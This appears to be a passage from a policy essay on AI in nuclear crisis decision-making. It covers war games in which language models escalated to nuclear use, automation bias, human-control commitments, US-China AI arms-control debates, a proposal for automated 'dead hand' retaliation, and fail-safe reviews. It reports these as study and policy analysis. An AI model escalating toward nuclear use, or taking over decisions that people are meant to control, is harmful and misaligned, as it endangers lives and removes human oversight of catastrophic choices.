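The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until one side had reached tactical nuclear use, which was another reason to escalate that far. The models did not see the numerical values, but they could see the results of earlier turns. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A model that escalated under these conditions may have been playing the game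 well, and it might behave differently if the rules rewarded compromise.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of the scenario. No people played the same game for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined US–China crisis.

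Payne reports that all three models in the simulation treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as a distinct threshold, though they often crossed it, and that GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes away from cities. Some commentators have drawn more from the simulation than it can support. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, treat it as proof that AI systems do not observe the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The results may also not apply to the stronger models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. Payne has published the code, so other researchers can run the same games with newer models.

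Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The games are more useful as a warning about taking advice from these models. A model that recommends restraint in an open-ended exercise may recommend something very different when an official tells it that time is running out.

### Different ideas of deterrence

Rivals could also misread each other even when every system works as intended. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Luba Zatsepina argues that Russia and Western countries mean different things by deterrence, and that AI could amplify the difference.

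In Western thinking, a country deters an attack by threatening to respond to it. The corresponding Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". It covers military and non-military measures in peace and war, including early action to hold an opponent back. Western governments generally prefer to be clear about what would provoke a response, while Russia's 2024 nuclear policy document stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

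If Russia moved nuclear-capable missiles towards a border during a crisis, a Russian planner might see this as a way to stop NATO from going further. A Western system whose designers assumed that such movements precede an attack would report that an attack was becoming more likely. NATO might then raise its alert level, which a Russian system could classify as preparation for the intervention Moscow was trying to prevent. Officials make such mistakes without AI, but Zatsepina thinks they are more likely to accept one from a machine, because its conclusion can seem more objective than a colleague's and they may not be able to see the assumptions behind it.

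Russian military thinkers have long been interested in "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. If Western officials relied on software to interpret Russian behaviour, Russian planners would have a reason to tailor their actions to the software.

Zatsepina argues conceptually, drawing on Russian doctrine and statements by Russian leaders, and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. Other scholars whom Zatsepina cites think AI could help governments understand their adversaries' motives and red lines. A system trained on Russian doctrine could, for instance, give officials a Russian interpretation of the missile movement alongside the Western one. Zatsepina replies that the stabilising uses of AI depend on transparency and mutual trust, which are scarce. This objection is more persuasive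 for systems that rivals would have to share than for one that a government builds to correct its own analysts.

Such a system would still depend on its training data. Zatsepina cites the analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found that many in the West believed Russia planned to exploit a gap in low-yield nuclear weapons to leave Washington without a good response. Kofman and Fink could not find that logic in Russian military doctrine. A system trained mainly on Western assessments could repeat the mistake.

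## Keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons

A government can require a person to approve every nuclear launch and still let software shape the decision. If an AI system gives a president a false warning of an incoming attack, the president may approve retaliation. Chivvis and Kavanagh saw a similar danger in the non-nuclear crisis in the Taiwan workshop, and they warn that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough "to prevent the AI from effectively running the show".

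### How an AI adviser could sway a group

Groupthink is the tendency of people in a close group to settle on one view and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Suppose every senior adviser wants warships to escort freighters through the blockade. A junior official sees a flaw in the plan but keeps quiet, because contradicting the defense secretary could end their career. The president could ask an AI assistant, which has no career to lose, for the best arguments against the plan, and the official might then feel free to speak.

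The same assistant could make groupthink worse if people assume it knows more than they do. One expert at the workshop compared an AI system at a national security meeting to Henry Kissinger at the table. Kissinger was secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and few people would casually contradict him on foreign policy. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an intelligence analyst might be similarly hesitant to challenge an AI system, especially when time is short. The group could then sideline its most experienced specialists.

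A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect one person working alone. If one official makes this mistake, a colleague may catch it. But in a group that defers to the machine, each person takes the others' acceptance of its answer as a reason to accept it too.

This deference could also give more influence to the agency that built the system. Advisers know that a general speaks for the Defense Department and can allow for that. If the department's AI assistant makes the same recommendation, they may take it for neutral analysis. The State Department could challenge it with its own assistant, but if both departments had bought the same company's model, the two assistants might give the same advice because of a shared flaw.

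### Training and its limits

Chivvis and Kavanagh propose training officials with AI systems before a crisis, because they think this experience could determine whether a system helps or harms them during one. Officials who have used a system should know its strengths and weaknesses. For example, it may be no better than human experts at judgements that depend heavily on context.

But a little experience may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone,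 but it suggests that a short course could leave officials more trusting of AI than before.

Presidents and cabinet members have little time for longer training. Companies also update their models so often that officials may have trained on a version that is no longer in use. Nobody can practise with a system in a real nuclear crisis, so even well-trained officials would rely on what they had seen in exercises.

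### What Chivvis has said about human control

Chivvis and Kavanagh write that AI will not "replace the need for humans to make high-level strategic choices" or to judge between different sources of information. This is mainly a claim about what AI will be able to do. They expect leaders in a crisis to be reluctant to leave the final decision to an AI assistant, but they do not propose a rule about who may order a nuclear launch.

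Chivvis hosted the 2025 podcast with Colin Kahl, and many of his remarks were questions. He asked whether the United States was powerful enough to set the terms for military AI instead of accepting that machines would make more of the decisions. Kahl answered that people should always decide whether to use force, but that they cannot always guide a drone to its target because jamming can cut its link to the pilot.

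Chivvis said that most people want a human to decide on war. He also worried that exaggerated fear of losing to China could push the United States into steps it would later regret. Neither the article nor the podcast contains a detailed nuclear launch policy.

### Norms modelled on arms control

Chivvis and Kavanagh also want the United States and its adversaries, especially China, to agree on acceptable uses of AI. They compare this to an arms control regime and think it could make crises more stable by reducing the uncertainty that leads to misperception. For example, if both navies had promised to keep people in charge of their weapons, an American commander would have less reason to wonder whether a weapon had fired without a human order.

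Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledged several obstacles to an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would have to agree on principles and find a way to check that both were following them. Commercial firms lead in AI, so promises about government laboratories would not be enough, and the technology changes quickly. American and Chinese officials had held preliminary talks in May 2024, but Chivvis and Kavanagh expected slow progress.

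In the podcast, Kahl doubted that Washington and Beijing would make their companies slow down, and Chivvis replied that this was effectively what arms control was about. Kahl pointed out that inspectors can count bombers on a runway but cannot easily monitor a technology that will be part of almost everything. Chivvis agreed that this was "a real problem". They agreed more on narrower talks about dangers both countries share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

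The problem is serious for Chivvis and Kavanagh's proposal because the proposal is meant to reduce uncertainty. If Washington cannot check whether China has kept people in the loop, China's promise to do so will remove only some of the doubt about whether a person ordered a shot.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that the other two obstacles are real but often overstated. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement need not keep up with every new model. Private companies' testing standards are partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a secret government program. The second point is less persuasive for nuclear forces, because a company's published tests show little about how a military has adapted its model.

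### The 2024 chapter on coexistence

Four months after the AI article, Chivvis set out a broader plan for relations with China in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the two countries might live together peacefully. His chapter presents one possible future without predicting it. He looks back to détente, the easing of tensions in the 1970s that allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to sign arms control agreements.

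In this future, a rough military balance in East Asia gives each side good reason to expect little gain from a war. Washington also reassures Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese moves towards independence. The two governments can then add what Chivvis calls "scaffolding", which includes military procedures for managing crises, arms control, and cooperation on global issues such as AI norms, climate change and health. Chivvis acknowledges an important difference from détente. By the late 1960s, Washington and Moscow basically agreed on what the status quo in Europe was, while Washington and Beijing disagree about what it is in Taiwan.

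Chivvis thinks China's plan to have 1,500 operational warheads by 2035 could make deterrence across the Taiwan Strait harder, because China may conclude that a large arsenal gives it more freedom to use conventional force. But he also sees a "silver lining", since with more warheads China should feel surer that it could retaliate after an attack, and so have more to gain from arms talks. The talks could limit the number of weapons or create ways to communicate and step back in a crisis.

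The chapter does not connect nuclear weapons to AI. But if Horowitz is right that confidence in retaliation makes automation less tempting, China's build-up could make it more willing to keep people in control. However, Chivvis's optimism depends on the United States not radically changing its own forces. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences, later called Golden Dome. If Chinese leaders think it could stop the missiles that survived an attack, even 1,500 warheads may not reassure them.

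### What governments have promised

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a US president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the launch order to the warnings and assessments behind it. But a later president could change this policy, and it could not ensure that the person in the loop would question the software.

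The agreement Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 brought in China, but it covered only the decision to launch, not the information leaders would base it on. Kahl said that it took years to get China to agree and that Xi did so partly as a favour to Biden, who was about to leave office. No follow-up talks had taken place by May 2026, according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington research institute.

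CNAS hoped that Trump would use his visit to Beijing that month to reaffirm the promise and start expert talks on carrying it out. It also wanted the two sides to discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen if an autonomous ship from one country hit a ship from the other. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found that neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues, and that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) refers to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the phrase seems to describe relations in general, not the nuclear balance that specialists usually mean by strategic stability.

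AI featured more prominently when Xi visited Washington in September. The leaders agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's summary of the talks called for keeping AI under human control and continuing the dialogue (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). But Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, complained that the meeting produced no further details. The planned channel might be only an understanding that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls. They probably couldn't find out quickly whether a Chinese drone had malfunctioned unless they also had good contacts in their armed forces.

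Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go beyond the Lima statement by covering conventional operations, and a war over Taiwan would probably begin with those. But a person can be involved without being in control. An officer who switches on an automated system is involved, even if the system then picks every target. People were also involved throughout the near-miss with the Chinese ship earlier in the year.

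Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement in Shenzhen, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though the dialogue could include it. The prospects for wider rules on AI looked poor. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi disagreed about global regulation.

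### The case against an agreement with China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek AI arms control at all, because China favours such agreements with the intention of breaking them. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that its own side does not. They also say that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control as warnings.

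They consider verification almost impossible because the same AI model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote this part of the paper after a conversation with one of them.) Instead of relying on verification, they would deny China and its allies the resources to build advanced AI, such as chips, manufacturing tools and skilled people.

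This argument is stronger against limits on AI capabilities than against a promise about nuclear launches. The United States gives up little by promising to keep people in control, because that was already its stated policy before the agreement with Xi. The main danger if China cheated would be that American officials who believed the promise might mistake an automated attack for one Beijing had deliberately ordered.

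Denying China chips would not solve this problem either. A country does not need advanced AI to automate retaliation, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter with Cold War technology. Buyers also get around export controls. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite criminal charges in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to such chips through cloud services.

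Export controls could also hinder talks. Kahl said that China had sometimes offered to discuss AI and strategic stability only if Washington lifted them. But according to Bessent, Xi agreed to keep people involved in military decisions even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNAS accepts that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, including one on cybersecurity in 2015, but argues that talks also let Washington explain how it would respond to particular actions.

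### The case for automatic retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin challenged human control more directly in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (War on the Rocks, 2019). They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and send the order before the enemy destroyed the American command system. They proposed considering an AI-based system that would detect the attack and direct a response according to decisions made in advance.

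The proposal addresses a real problem in deterrence. An enemy might be tempted to strike first if it thinks it can kill the president or cut the communication links before anyone orders retaliation. Automatic retaliation would remove that reason to strike first. Its supporters can also argue that people would still be making the decision, but earlier and with more time to think.

But if the decision is made in advance, nobody can question a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did, or consider a last-minute message from the other side. The United States also has submarines that could retaliate long after an attack, so it does not have to respond within minutes. It has to make sure that someone with authority survives and can reach the submarines, which it can do with backup communications and clear rules about who takes command.

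Lowther and McGiffin's argument is most persuasive if an attack could cut off everyone with the authority to order a nuclear launch. Even then, a government could pass the decision to other people, as most accounts say Perimeter does. An American system that launched without anyone's approval would also make it very hard for the United States to ask China to keep people in control.

### Fail-safe reviews

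Some supporters of human control do not think that promising it is enough. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI could influence how leaders detect threats, judge an enemy's intentions and compare their options, even if it had no role in the launch. She thinks it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if events move so fast that they need AI to keep up.

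Williams wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks on whether accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised actions could lead to nuclear use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment would mostly behave as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions. Williams writes that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many of those who run nuclear forces don't understand the models.

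Such a review could trace a warning from the satellite to the president and identify every point where AI selected, summarised or interpreted the information. Reviewers could then feed in false data and see whether anyone noticed. They could also check whether two reports that appeared to confirm each other came from the same model, and whether officers had enough time and authority to reject an AI's conclusions.

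Each country can do this alone, without trusting its rivals or letting foreign inspectors see its secrets. But the secrecy also means a rival would learn little from the results. Because developers keep changing their models, a review could be out of date within months unless the government repeated the tests after every major update.
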